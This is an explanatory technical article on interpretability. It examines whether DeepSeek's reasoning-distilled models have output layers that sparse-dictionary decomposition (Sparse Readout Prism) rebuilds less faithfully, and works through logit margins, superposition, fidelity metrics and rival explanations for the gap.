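# Does reasoning distillation make a model's output layer harder to decompose?

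## The output layer and two ways of training a model to reason

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a vector of up to a few thousand numbers, then multiplies that vector by a large matrix, the output layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Interpretability researchers want to break the output layer into parts that a person can understand, so that they can explain why one token scored higher than another.

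In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the output layers of eight open models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They rebuilt each layer from a learned set of features, substituted it for the original, and counted how often both ranked the same token first. DeepSeek made two of the eight, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by reasoning distillation, which here means training smaller existing models on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. For these two, the original and rebuilt layers agreed on about 75 per cent of test cases, compared with 89 to 90 per cent for the three Qwen3.5 models and Ministral-3-8B.

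We cannot conclude from the numbers that reasoning distillation makes an output layer harder to decompose, because the models come from different families and differ in much besides distillation. He and colleagues point out that isolating the effect of distillation would require comparing each distilled model with its own base model, the checkpoint from which its training started. They did not make that comparison.

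### From hidden state to token scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model holds one vector, the hidden state, which each layer updates. After the last layer the model rescales this vector (the "final normalisation") and multiplies it by the output layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Ministral-3-8B the output layer has 131,072 rows of 4,096 numbers. Researchers also call it the unembedding matrix, the LM head or W_U.

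A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row and the hidden state. For example, a toy model might have two dimensions, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a hidden state of (2, 1).

| Token | Row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 0.67 |
| so | (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | 0.24 |
| thus | (2, −1) | 2×2 + 1×(−1) = 3 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two tokens' logits is their margin. Here "wait" has a margin of 1 over "so", which makes it *e*¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. The margin is also the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two tokens' rows. In this example, (2, 1)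 · (1, −1) = 1. Real margins can be much larger. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a margin of 20.37 over "insect", which makes it about 700 million times as likely.

The rows stay fixed while the model runs, so the context affects the logits only through the hidden state. If a different sentence produced the state (1, 2), the logits would be 4, 5 and 0, and "so" would have the highest logit. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the same output-layer multiplication to hidden states from intermediate layers.

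A model needs a second matrix at its input, to turn each incoming token into a starting vector. The output layer is "tied" if it shares this matrix and "untied" if it has its own. Tying saves parameters, especially in small models. Lopardo and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the two matrices hold over 73 per cent of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9 per cent in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They also note that larger models are now more often untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied.

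*Representational Capacity* (2026) compared the input and output vectors of the same token in several untied models and found them largely at right angles to each other. The two distilled models are also untied, so further training can change the output row that scores "wait" without changing the input vector that represents "wait" when it appears in a prompt.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

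The output layer has a single row for "bug", which the model uses in sentences about both insects and software. Decomposition aims to split this row into an insect part, a software part and perhaps a spelling part. Interpretability researchers call such parts features. Each feature is a property with its own direction in the model's vector space, and a vector is a weighted sum of the features present in it.

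A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They gave a network two dimensions for five features. It stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

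The cost is interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.87)
- c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5. If only feature a is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the resulting vector with the three directions are 1 for a, which is correct, and −0.5 for b and c, which should be 0. A simple non-linear step that sets negative readings to zero makes all three exact. If a and b are both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the same step both features appear at half their true strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when no features are present. Superposition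 therefore works well as long as few features occur together.

An analyst of a trained network has the reverse problem of finding the directions from the known vectors. The analyst can try to recover them with a sparse dictionary, which is a list of directions, usually many more than there are dimensions, chosen so that each vector in a collection is close to a weighted sum of just a few. The restriction to a few is essential because the same vector can be written as a sum in many ways. In the triangle above, a + b + c is zero, so a + b is the same vector as 2a + 2b + c and infinitely many other mixtures. If the weights can't be negative, the mixture with the fewest terms is a + b.

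The usual tool for finding such a list is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its own input. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) gives a compact form, which multiplies a vector *x* by an encoder matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by a decoder matrix, whose columns are the dictionary's directions. Training penalises both the error in the copy and the number or size of the active features. Researchers mostly fit sparse autoencoders to hidden states collected while a model reads text. He et al. fitted theirs to the rows of the output layer. Each token has one fixed row, so sparsity here means that each row is built from a small part of the dictionary.

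Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that a method has found a network's true feature directions from the claim that the network behaves as before when copies replace its vectors. A dictionary can meet the second claim without meeting the first, so a close copy is weaker evidence of true feature directions than it may seem.

### Reward and imitation

Developers have two main ways of turning an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length before it answers.

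One way to train a model to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact matching of mathematical answers as typical checks. In the *Tulu 3* version, training maximises the checker's score minus a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of a reference copy.

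DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train its own large models, as DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, took each answer's reward, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in right answers and lowers it for those in wrong ones, without showing the model how to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained this way directly from a base model, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and its answers grew much longer during training. DeepSeek-R1 went through several alternating rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning.

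The other method, reasoning distillation, trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a strong reasoning model, the teacher. The teacher writes out its solutions, and the student then undergoes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these traces, which raises the probability of the teacher's next token at every position.

Distillation and RLVR both act on the output layer through the same softmax. In the toy model, with hidden state (2, 1), suppose the teacher's next token is "so", to which the student gives a probability of 0.24. If the output layer is being trained, one step moves the row for "so" towards the hidden state by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, and moves the rows for "wait" and "thus" away from it in proportion to their probabilities, 0.67 and 0.09. The lower the probability the student gives the teacher's token, the further that token's row moves. In RLVR the model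 generates the text itself, so most of the tokens already had a fair probability when it wrote them, and the drift penalty, where developers keep it, further limits how much the model changes. This is a reason to suspect that distillation moves the output rows more than RLVR does, but the rows would have to be measured to confirm it.

DeepSeek-AI trained its student models on 804,745 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning traces from a checkpoint of R1 that had finished its first round of reinforcement learning. The company sampled several answers to each prompt, kept only correct ones, and discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The remaining 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and came largely from the training data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Mathematics made up almost half of all samples and code another quarter. Samples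 averaged 5,355 tokens, so one pass through the data came to about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student made two or three passes. The company did not apply reinforcement learning to the students afterwards. It noted that this could raise performance substantially, but left it to others.

This produced six student models, four based on Alibaba's Qwen family and two on Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B. They scored 55.5 and 50.4 per cent respectively on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, a widely used general model at the time.

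At a larger size, the company tried both routes on Qwen2.5-32B. The version trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0 per cent on the same test, and the distilled version scored 72.6 per cent. This result explains why distillation became attractive for small models. The scores don't show what either route does to the output layer, because two models can differ widely in skill and still have nearly the same output rows.

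### What "harder to decompose" can mean

The phrase covers three different things, and a model can do badly on one of them and well on another.

"Harder to decompose" may mean that a dictionary of a given size leaves more of the variation in the output layer's rows unexplained. This depends only on the output layer's weights, so if distillation left a student's output layer identical to its base model's, the layer would be no harder to decompose in this sense, however much the rest of the network changed.

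It may also mean that the rebuilt layer predicts worse, which the gap of roughly 14 percentage points measures. This depends on the hidden states as well as the rows. Suppose that a dictionary rebuilds the toy model's row for "so" as (1.4, 1.2) instead of (1, 2), and gets the other two rows right. For the hidden state (2, 1), the logit for "so" is still 4, because the error is at right angles to the state. For the hidden state (1, 2), the same error lowers the logit from 5 to 3.8, and "wait", at 4, takes first place. A student could therefore lose accuracy under a rebuilt output layer merely because training had turned its hidden states in a direction where errors in the rows change the logits more, or had brought the logits of its leading tokens closer together.

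This also happens in practice, without any distillation. For Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, He and colleagues rebuilt the output layer. The rebuilt layer captured 83 per cent of the variation among the rows, but its top token matched the original's only a third of the time.

Lastly, "harder to decompose" may mean that a model's intermediate states are harder to read through the output layer, so that the logit lens gives less sensible tokens in the middle layers. The logit lens applies the original output layer to these states without needing a dictionary, and its readings depend on how far the middle layers share the directions that the last layer uses. Distillation could reduce that agreement without changing any row of the output layer, and a perfect dictionary would not restore it.

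## Fitting a sparse dictionary to the output layer

Comparing how hard different output layers are to decompose requires using the same procedure on each. He et al. call their procedure Sparse Readout Prism. It fits a sparse autoencoder to the fixed weights of a trained transformer instead of to its hidden states, and they know of no earlier work that did this. One fit takes 6 to 12 hours on a single NVIDIA A40 graphics card.

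### From rows to features

The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract a shared offset μ from each token's row w_v and divide the result by its length, so that every row has length 1.
2. Pass the row through an encoder, which produces one number per feature. Keep the *k* largest numbers and set the rest to zero. This is what makes it a "TopK" autoencoder.
3. Multiply each remaining number by its feature's direction d_i and add up the products. The sum is a copy of the normalised row.
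4. Multiply the copy by the row's original length and add μ back.

Each row then has the form

w_v = μ + Σ_i z_{v,i} d_i + r_v

where z_{v,i} is the amount of feature *i* in the row for token *v*, and r_v is the residual, which is whatever the copy missed. The equation always holds exactly, because the residual absorbs every error. The dictionary is only useful if the residual is small where it matters.

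In the main results, *k* is 256 and the dictionary has 32 features per hidden-state dimension, which gives 65,536 features for Qwen3.5-2B and 131,072 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. He and colleagues keep μ outside the dictionary because every row contains it, so as a feature it would take up one of the 256 places for every token.

Normalising gives long and short rows equal weight during training, but the last step scales the errors back up. If the copies of two rows are each off by 10 per cent, and one row is twice as long as the other, its error is also twice as large.

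### Why there are two losses

Training minimises a row loss plus λ times a logit loss. The row loss measures the difference between the normalised rows and the rebuilt rows. Sparse autoencoders usually use squared distance for this. The logit loss penalises the difference between the logits computed from the original rows and from the rebuilt rows, using hidden states from just before the output layer.

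The row loss alone would penalize all errors of the same length equally. The toy model's faulty copy of the row for "so" has a squared error of 0.8 regardless of the input, yet it changed the top token for only one of the two hidden states. A loss on logits pushes the errors into directions in which hidden states rarely point.

The logit loss has a small weight, λ, which rises to 0.001 only after 70 per cent of the training steps. In a matched test on Qwen3.5-9B, this delayed schedule cut the error in the top token's logit from 6.4 to 3.8 per cent and left row explained variance unchanged at 0.567.

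He and colleagues describe their method as using only the model's weights and no text corpus. This isn't quite true of the logit loss, which needs hidden states from running the model on some text. This loss has such a small weight that the choice of text probably matters little, but a dictionary for a reasoning model could come out differently if the hidden states came from reasoning traces instead of ordinary web text.

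### Splitting a margin into features

Substituting the formula for each row into the margin between tokens A and B, *h* · (w_A − w_B), gives

margin = Σ_i (z_{A,i} − z_{B,i}) (h · d_i) + h · (r_A − r_B)

The offset μ appears in both rows and cancels. Each term in the sum is one feature's signed contribution, in logits. Its first factor is the feature's coefficient in A's row minus its coefficient in B's, which the weights fix. Its second factor is the dot product of the hidden state with the feature's direction, which depends on the context. If "bug" had a coefficient of 2 on a software-defect feature, "insect" had 0, and the dot product were 3, the feature would add 6 logits to the margin of "bug" over "insect".

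In the earlier sentence about the programmer, Qwen3.5-2B's margin for "bug" over "insect" is +20.37. The feature contributions add up to +20.43, leaving a residual of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features that are strongest in the rows for words about defects, crashes and debugging, and none of the leading features concerns insects. In a sentence about insects, with "error" as the competing token, the features supporting "bug" have strongest rows that include "mosquito", "bee" and "beetle". The residual there is larger, at 18.5 per cent of the margin.

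Contributions can also cancel. When Qwen3.5-2B has to name the appropriate next action for a source that "has not been checked yet", its logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". The final layer contributes a net 0.7 logits to this margin. Features for verifying and checking contribute 3.5 logits at that layer, but other features, including those for "assume" and related verbs, offset most of that.

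These explanations are shorter than a full row, but accounting for 80 per cent of the absolute contributions to a typical score still takes 65 to 107 features across six of the models. Displays such as the one for "bug" show only the largest contributions.

### What each fidelity measure can miss

The rebuilt output layer leaves out the residuals, and no single measure shows everything that is lost with them.

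Row explained variance is 1 − Σ_v ‖w_v − ŵ_v‖² / Σ_v ‖w_v − w̄‖², where ŵ_v is the rebuilt row and w̄ the average row. A perfect copy scores 1, and one that gives every token the average row scores 0. The measure does not account for how often the model uses a token or which directions its hidden states take. A dictionary can also score higher than another while matching the model's top token less often. A Qwen3.5-9B dictionary trained to use 256 features per row, then cut down to 128, had a row explained variance of 0.816, compared with 0.621 for a smaller dictionary trained with 128 from the start. But the top token matched the original model's in only 74 per cent of cases with the larger dictionary, compared with 85 per cent with the smaller one.

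Top-1 agreement measures only whether the original and rebuilt layers rank the same token first, so a swap between two nearly tied tokens counts as a complete failure. For the Qwen3.5 models, agreement rose to between 97 and 100 per cent when He and colleagues counted only cases with a margin of at least 2 logits. Agreement also depends on the evaluation, so comparisons are safest within one table. For these models, it is 89 to 90 per cent in the main results but 82 to 84 per cent on ordinary web text, as reported in an appendix.

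KL divergence measures how far the rebuilt layer's probabilities *q* are from the original's *p*. In bits, it is Σ_v p_v log₂(p_v / q_v). For the toy model's faulty row and the state (1, 2), it is 0.24 bits. For the Qwen3.5 models and Ministral-3-8B, the median is 0.09 to 0.14 bits, but medians don't show how large the divergence is in the worst cases. KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so a layer with a very low divergence could still produce a badly wrong logit for a rare but dangerous word that a researcher is studying.

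The remaining measures apply to individual scores, mostly margins. Relative error is |exact − rebuilt| / (|exact| + δ), with δ set to 0 or 0.5. With δ at 0, the ratio becomes very large when two tokens are nearly tied, and setting δ to 0.5 reduces this effect. Sign agreement is the share of margins for which the exact and rebuilt layers give the same token the higher score. It was at least 91 per cent for all eight models, but it ignores the size of the margins, and guessing would get about half of the signs right.

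With δ at 0, coverage is the share of margins rebuilt with the right sign and a relative error below one half. The sign condition is redundant, because an error smaller than the margin cannot change its sign. Coverage depends heavily on the size of the margins tested. In results pooled over six models, the average error was nearly the same for small and large margins, between 0.64 and 0.71 logits, but coverage was 23 per cent for margins below 0.5 logits and 97 per cent for margins of 2 or more. A model with smaller margins would therefore score worse even if its rows were rebuilt equally well.

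The software that He and colleagues released with their dictionaries checks each query separately and withholds the explanation if the rebuilt layer does not preserve the relevant score.

### Baselines and controls

The main test used about 1,350 margins per model, from prompts such as one that gives an old password and then a new one, and asks which is current. The sparse dictionaries reached 72 to 81 per cent coverage on six models. He and colleagues left the two Gemma-4 models out of this comparison because these models apply a non-linear cap to their logits.

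The dictionaries did better than six simpler methods that use the geometry of the rows, including clustering, principal components, and a regression on the 128 nearest rows. Their lead over the best of the six ranged from 8.9 percentage points for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 17.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. Their average error was 0.69 logits, compared with 1.97 for the regression.

To test whether the sparse dictionary leads because of its size, He and colleagues built a dictionary of 65,536 cluster centres with 256 active per row, the same size as the sparse dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B. The clustering dictionary's coverage on that model was 18 points lower. The comparison is less strict for models with 4,096 dimensions, where the sparse dictionary has twice as many features as the clustering one. Some of the sparse dictionary's lead may also come from the logit loss, which gives it some information about hidden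 states, whereas the simpler methods use only the rows.

Another control kept the features but shuffled the coefficients among tokens, so that "bug" might get the coefficients of an unrelated word. Coverage then fell below 10 per cent on all five Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models, and sign agreement fell to about chance. The result therefore depends on which features are matched to which tokens.

He and colleagues also removed one feature's direction at a time from the hidden state and measured the change in the margin with the original output layer. The predicted contributions explained 83 to 93 per cent of the variance in the measured changes, compared with at most 6 per cent for random directions. But in the Qwen3.5 models, the margin moved 1.3 to 1.7 times as far as predicted. This can happen because removing direction d_i also removes part of every feature whose direction overlaps with it,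 so the change equals the predicted contribution only if the overlaps and the residual cancel or vanish. He and colleagues suggest overlap as the explanation but did not isolate its effect. They did not rerun the model after each removal, so the test checks the account of the output layer but not how the model arrived at its hidden state.

### What unstable features mean for "decompose"

A number called the seed sets the random choices that training begins with. If an output layer had one true set of parts, dictionaries trained from different seeds should find the same parts. He et al. trained six dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B, three at each of two widths. All six predicted about equally well, with top-1 agreement between 80.5 and 84.8 per cent. This spread is much smaller than the 14-point gap for the distilled models, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain that gap.

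The features differed between dictionaries. At the larger width, the median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in another dictionary was about 0.33, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The groups of tokens were more stable. For 63 pairs of tokens, He and colleagues listed the tokens that each dictionary grouped with each token in the pair. Lists for the same token and pair from different seeds had a Jaccard overlap of 0.21 to 0.24, so two lists of equal length would share a little over a third of their entries. Lists for unrelated pairs had an overlap of less than 0.02. About 90 per cent of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary whose tokens overlapped more than expected by chance. A single feature in one dictionary was often split into several in another, and up to three of these together typically covered 83 to 90 per cent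 of its tokens.

Changing the training recipe altered the groupings more than changing the seed did. The published Qwen3.5-2B dictionary, which used different preprocessing, shared only 36 per cent of the groupings that were stable across the seeds.

A dictionary is one of many ways to write the same rows as sparse sums, so "decompose" means less here than in chemistry, where every correct analysis of water finds hydrogen and oxygen. A claim that depends on the exact direction of feature 23,180 may not hold after retraining. The claim that words about software defects support "bug" in a given sentence is more likely to hold. A low score shows that one recipe with a given number of features copies a layer poorly, but a different recipe might do better.

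### As many features as tokens

For Ministral-3-8B, the dictionary has 131,072 features, as many as the output layer has rows. It could therefore copy the layer perfectly by making each token's row a separate feature. This lookup table would score 100 per cent on coverage and top-1 agreement, and shuffling its coefficients would ruin it just as it ruins the real dictionary. But it would explain nothing, because a high score for "bug" could be traced only to the model favouring "bug".

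The trained dictionary is not such a table, because its rows share features. Each row uses 256 features, so the average feature is used in 256 rows, although just over half of the features appear in fewer than one row in a thousand. A lookup table could not distinguish two meanings of a word, because the word would always have the same single feature. He and colleagues tested whether the trained dictionary's features could do so for 20 ambiguous words. Using eight features per meaning, they identified the right meaning with a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent for Qwen3.5-2B and 92 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with about 41 per cent when they shuffled the labels. Using the full hidden state raised accuracy to 96 and 97 per cent. When they instead trained a classifier on ten features per word, randomly chosen features did nearly as well as the selected ones. Much of the accuracy therefore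 comes from information in the hidden state that many sets of directions would pick up.

The dictionary is sparse in the sense that each row of the output layer uses 0.2 per cent of its features. Once the dictionary is known, a single token can be described with 256 coefficients instead of 4,096 numbers, but the full copy of the layer isn't always smaller than the original. Ministral's output layer holds about 537 million numbers. The feature directions also take up 537 million, and the coefficients add 34 million, so the imperfect copy is about 6 per cent larger than the original. Qwen3.5-9B has 248,320 rows and the same number of features as Ministral, so its copy needs about 41 per cent fewer numbers than the original.

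More features and more coefficients per row generally make the copy better. For Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues report:

| Features | Active per row | Row explained variance | Top-1 agreement | Median KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 128 | 0.621 | 84.6% | 0.296 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 0.761 | 87.4% | 0.167 |
| 131,072 | 256 | 0.857 | 90.0% | 0.105 |

Using fewer coefficients per row would make explanations simpler, but with 64 instead of 256, about half of the features in a Qwen3.5-2B dictionary were never active, and both the reconstructed rows and the predictions were worse. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to fix the dictionary size and the number of active features. Setting the dictionary size to the same multiple of each model's hidden dimension isn't enough, because it gives Ministral one dictionary feature per row and Qwen3.5-9B only about half.

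### Singular values and signs

Singular value decomposition (SVD) decomposes the same matrix without training, writing the output layer as U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions in the hidden-state space, S gives the strength of each direction, and U gives each token's score on each direction. The decomposition is exact when all the directions are included, and it doesn't depend on a random seed.

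The drawback of shared directions is that every token has a score on every direction, so a margin can have thousands of terms. There can also be no more directions than dimensions. Keeping only the strongest directions loses a lot of information. Reconstructing Qwen3.5-9B's rows from 256 shared directions gave an explained variance of 0.155, compared with 0.857 when each row could choose its own 256 features from the dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which applies dictionaries to checkpoints from pretraining, points out that a sparse feature identifies a group of tokens as well as a direction.

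The strongest directions can still be informative. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), the 30 strongest directions of three output layers often had recognisable themes. One in GPT-OSS-120B favoured words from formal specifications, such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED". Several in Qwen2.5-1.5B favoured Korean characters, and the tightest in Gemma-2-2B favoured English spellings from before the nineteenth century. Miyashita measured the tightness of each direction as the average cosine between the rows of its 20 highest-scoring tokens. These scores averaged 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.39 for Gemma-2-2B. A high score means that the rows are close together, but the tokens may not share a meaning, as in the Korean clusters.

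Miyashita also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, a kind of comparison that is missing for the distilled models. Gemma-2-2B's scores changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some directions that favoured brackets and punctuation before tuning favoured words from several languages afterwards, which Miyashita attributes to post-training. The method can't establish this, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and the published code lists only the tokens at the positive end, so a flipped sign would produce a different list from the same weights. Qwen's singular values are also close together after the first, falling only from 22.9 to 14.3 over the next nineteen, so a small change in the weights can reorder or mix the directions.

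In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) propose a more radical approach, Bag of Dims, which treats each dimension of the hidden state separately and keeps only its sign. They define a concept as a set of dimensions whose signs agree across related tokens. For example, a dimension that is positive for 90 per cent of animal words and 30 per cent of the whole vocabulary scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.8, which passes their threshold of 0.75. To find a concept's output pattern, they add the output-layer rows of its tokens and take the sign of each entry.

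When Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every entry of the final hidden state with its sign (+1 or −1), four models kept 56 to 94 per cent of their top-5 accuracy in predicting the next token. Shuffling the signs among the dimensions reduced accuracy to zero. They also used the output patterns to steer text towards a chosen concept, which worked in 60 to 77 per cent of attempts. The dimensions best for detecting a concept had almost no relation to those best for producing it.

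This conflicts less with superposition than it may appear to, because a pattern of signs over many dimensions is still a direction, and different concepts can share dimensions. The accuracy test also simplifies the hidden state and leaves the output layer intact, so it doesn't show that the output matrix has simple parts. The sign patterns also don't add up to a token's logit, so they leave no residual for comparing one model's output layer with another's.

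## Why the rebuilt output layer predicts worse, and how to separate the causes

The dictionaries for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Ministral-3-8B explain the same share of the variance among the output rows, 0.888. But the rebuilt layer predicts much worse for the distilled model, so the difference must come from something that row explained variance doesn't measure. The errors may fall on tokens that the model often predicts, they may lie in directions along which the hidden states tend to be large, or the leading tokens may have closer scores.

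### How a row error becomes a logit error

The error in one token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's residual, *h* · r_v. This equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The error in the margin between tokens A and B is *h* · (r_A − r_B).

Take a model with two dimensions, in which the rows for A and B differ by (0.5, −0.5) and the hidden state is (5, 1). The exact margin is 5×0.5 − 1×0.5 = 2, so A wins. Suppose that a dictionary copies B's row perfectly and leaves a residual of length 0.6 in A's row. The outcome depends on the direction of that residual:

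| Residual in A's row | Error for state (5, 1) | Rebuilt margin | Error for state (10, 2) | Rebuilt margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 3.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The horizontal residual puts B ahead, while the vertical one leaves A ahead, although the row error is equally large in both cases.

Doubling the hidden state's length doubles both the margin and the error, so the same token still ranks first. Longer hidden states can therefore explain a higher KL divergence but not a loss of top-1 agreement. If A and B are the only tokens, the divergence for the horizontal residual rises from 1.2 to 2.9 bits when the state doubles in length.

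Averaged over many hidden states h, the squared error in a token's logit is r_vᵀ C r_v, where r_v is the residual in that token's row and C is the average of h hᵀ. Row explained variance weights all directions equally, as if C were the identity matrix. If the states concentrate in a few directions, a small residual along those directions can cause more logit error than a large one at right angles to them.

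The logit loss used in fitting only partly protects against this, because He et al. applied it only to the token with the highest logit at each position. The residual of the token with the second-highest logit affects the margin just as much, but only the row loss constrains it at that position.

### Near ties

Coverage rose steeply with margin size, even though the average error barely changed, because a small logit error can reverse a close ranking but not a clear one.

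A simple model shows how strong this effect is. If margin errors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the pooled mean absolute error of 0.69 logits, their standard deviation is 0.69 × √(π/2) ≈ 0.86. The chance that the error reverses a margin *m* is then Φ(−*m*/0.86), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 28 per cent for a margin of 0.5 logits, 12 per cent for a margin of 1 and 1 per cent for a margin of 2.

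The real errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A Gaussian with the same mean absolute error would put 95 per cent of errors below 1.7 logits, but the published 95th percentile is 2.34 and the largest error is 10.4. Errors close to zero are also more common than the Gaussian predicts. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the Gaussian would give coverage of about 12 per cent, compared with the actual 23 per cent. The calculation is therefore a rough guide to the size of the effect and probably understates reversals at large margins.

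The same pattern appears when He and colleagues vary the competing token for the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models. The rebuilt layer kept the top token ahead of the runner-up in 82 per cent of cases, the fifth-ranked token in 94 per cent, and a randomly sampled competitor in 99 per cent.

Top-1 agreement is stricter than any of these because the top token has to stay ahead of every competitor at once. If ten tokens each trail by 2 logits and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one overtakes it is about 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single token.

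We can use the Gaussian model to check whether near ties alone could produce the gap between the distilled models and the others. Suppose that in every test case, either two tokens are exactly tied and the error reverses them half the time, or the top token leads by 2 logits. Then 18 per cent of cases would have to be ties for agreement to be 90 per cent, and 49 per cent for it to be 75 per cent. Ties among several tokens would lower both shares, but if the errors were the same size in all models, the distilled models would still have to produce near ties far more often than the others.

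### Are the distilled models less decided on web text?

DeepSeek fine-tuned both students on long solutions and chat answers, which don't resemble ordinary web pages. On web pages, the students' leading tokens might therefore lie closer together than those of a model trained mainly to continue such text.

He and colleagues published agreement by margin size on C4, a collection of web text, only for the three Qwen3.5 models. They did not publish the size of the distilled models' margins on the same text, but the figures they did publish give three indirect clues.

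The median KL divergence is 0.49 bits for the Qwen student and 0.43 for the Llama student. If the errors in different tokens' logits are independent and Gaussian with variance s², the divergence can't exceed s²/2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and it approaches that limit when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A mean margin error of 0.69 logits corresponds to s² ≈ 0.37, which limits the divergence to about 0.27 bits. Spreading probability over more tokens would therefore not be enough to produce the published medians. The logit errors would also have to be larger, averaging about 0.9 logits per margin. That is plausible, since the mean error for individual models ranged from 0.43 to 1.22 logits.

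The Llama student's weakness doesn't seem to be specific to web text. In their test of removing feature directions, He and colleagues began with about 260 margins per model, from short prompts with the competing answers chosen in advance, and kept those the dictionary covered. Their counts imply coverage of about 47 per cent for the Llama student and 58 per cent for the Qwen student, compared with 62 to 72 per cent for the Qwen3.5 models and 79 per cent for Ministral. In the main coverage test, about 1,000 of the 1,350 margins came from C4 web text, and there the Llama student's 75.1 per cent was level with Qwen3.5-0.8B's 75.4. The comparison between the two tests is rough, because half of the C4 margins compare the top token with the average of the whole vocabulary, which is easy for every model.

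The last clue is weak evidence that unfamiliar text is a cause. In the test on ambiguous words, the Llama student gave the word that actually appeared a median rank of 1,131, compared with 174 for Qwen3.5-2B and 10 for Qwen3.5-9B. The student ranked these words low, but it could still have been confident about some other token.

These figures suggest that near ties explain at most part of the gap. To settle the question, one would only need to run the two students and their base models on the same web text and record the margin between the top two tokens.

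### Testing the rival causes against the published figures

The comparison models can also write out their thinking before answering, so the gap can't be read as a contrast between reasoning models and ordinary ones. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes Qwen3.5-9B as a post-trained model and highlights large-scale reinforcement learning in its development. That model writes out its thinking by default, and Qwen3.5-2B can do so as an option. Qwen reports that thinking first raises the 0.8-billion-parameter version's score on a general knowledge test from 48.5 to 59.5.

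He et al. list these post-trained checkpoints, not the base versions, as the sources of their dictionaries. The Gemma-4 checkpoints are instruction-tuned, but that alone doesn't show that Google trained them to reason. Ministral is the only base model of the eight.

Three of the four models with the highest agreement were trained to reason, so reasoning training in general doesn't make an output layer's predictions hard to rebuild. The remaining hypothesis is that distillation, or DeepSeek's version of it, does. The contrast with distilled models is uncertain, though, because the smaller Qwen3.5 models may also have learned from a larger model's outputs. Qwen's descriptions mention reinforcement learning but don't rule this out.

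The best published evidence for distillation as the cause is that the two students' top-1 agreement differs by less than one percentage point, even though they come from different families with different vocabularies and base training. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data is an obvious thing they share.

The Qwen student's mathematical base model can't be the cause in both students, since the Llama student started from a general-purpose model and has slightly lower agreement. It could still affect the Qwen student, whose row explained variance is 0.844, below the Llama student's 0.888 but almost the same as Qwen3.5-2B's 0.847.

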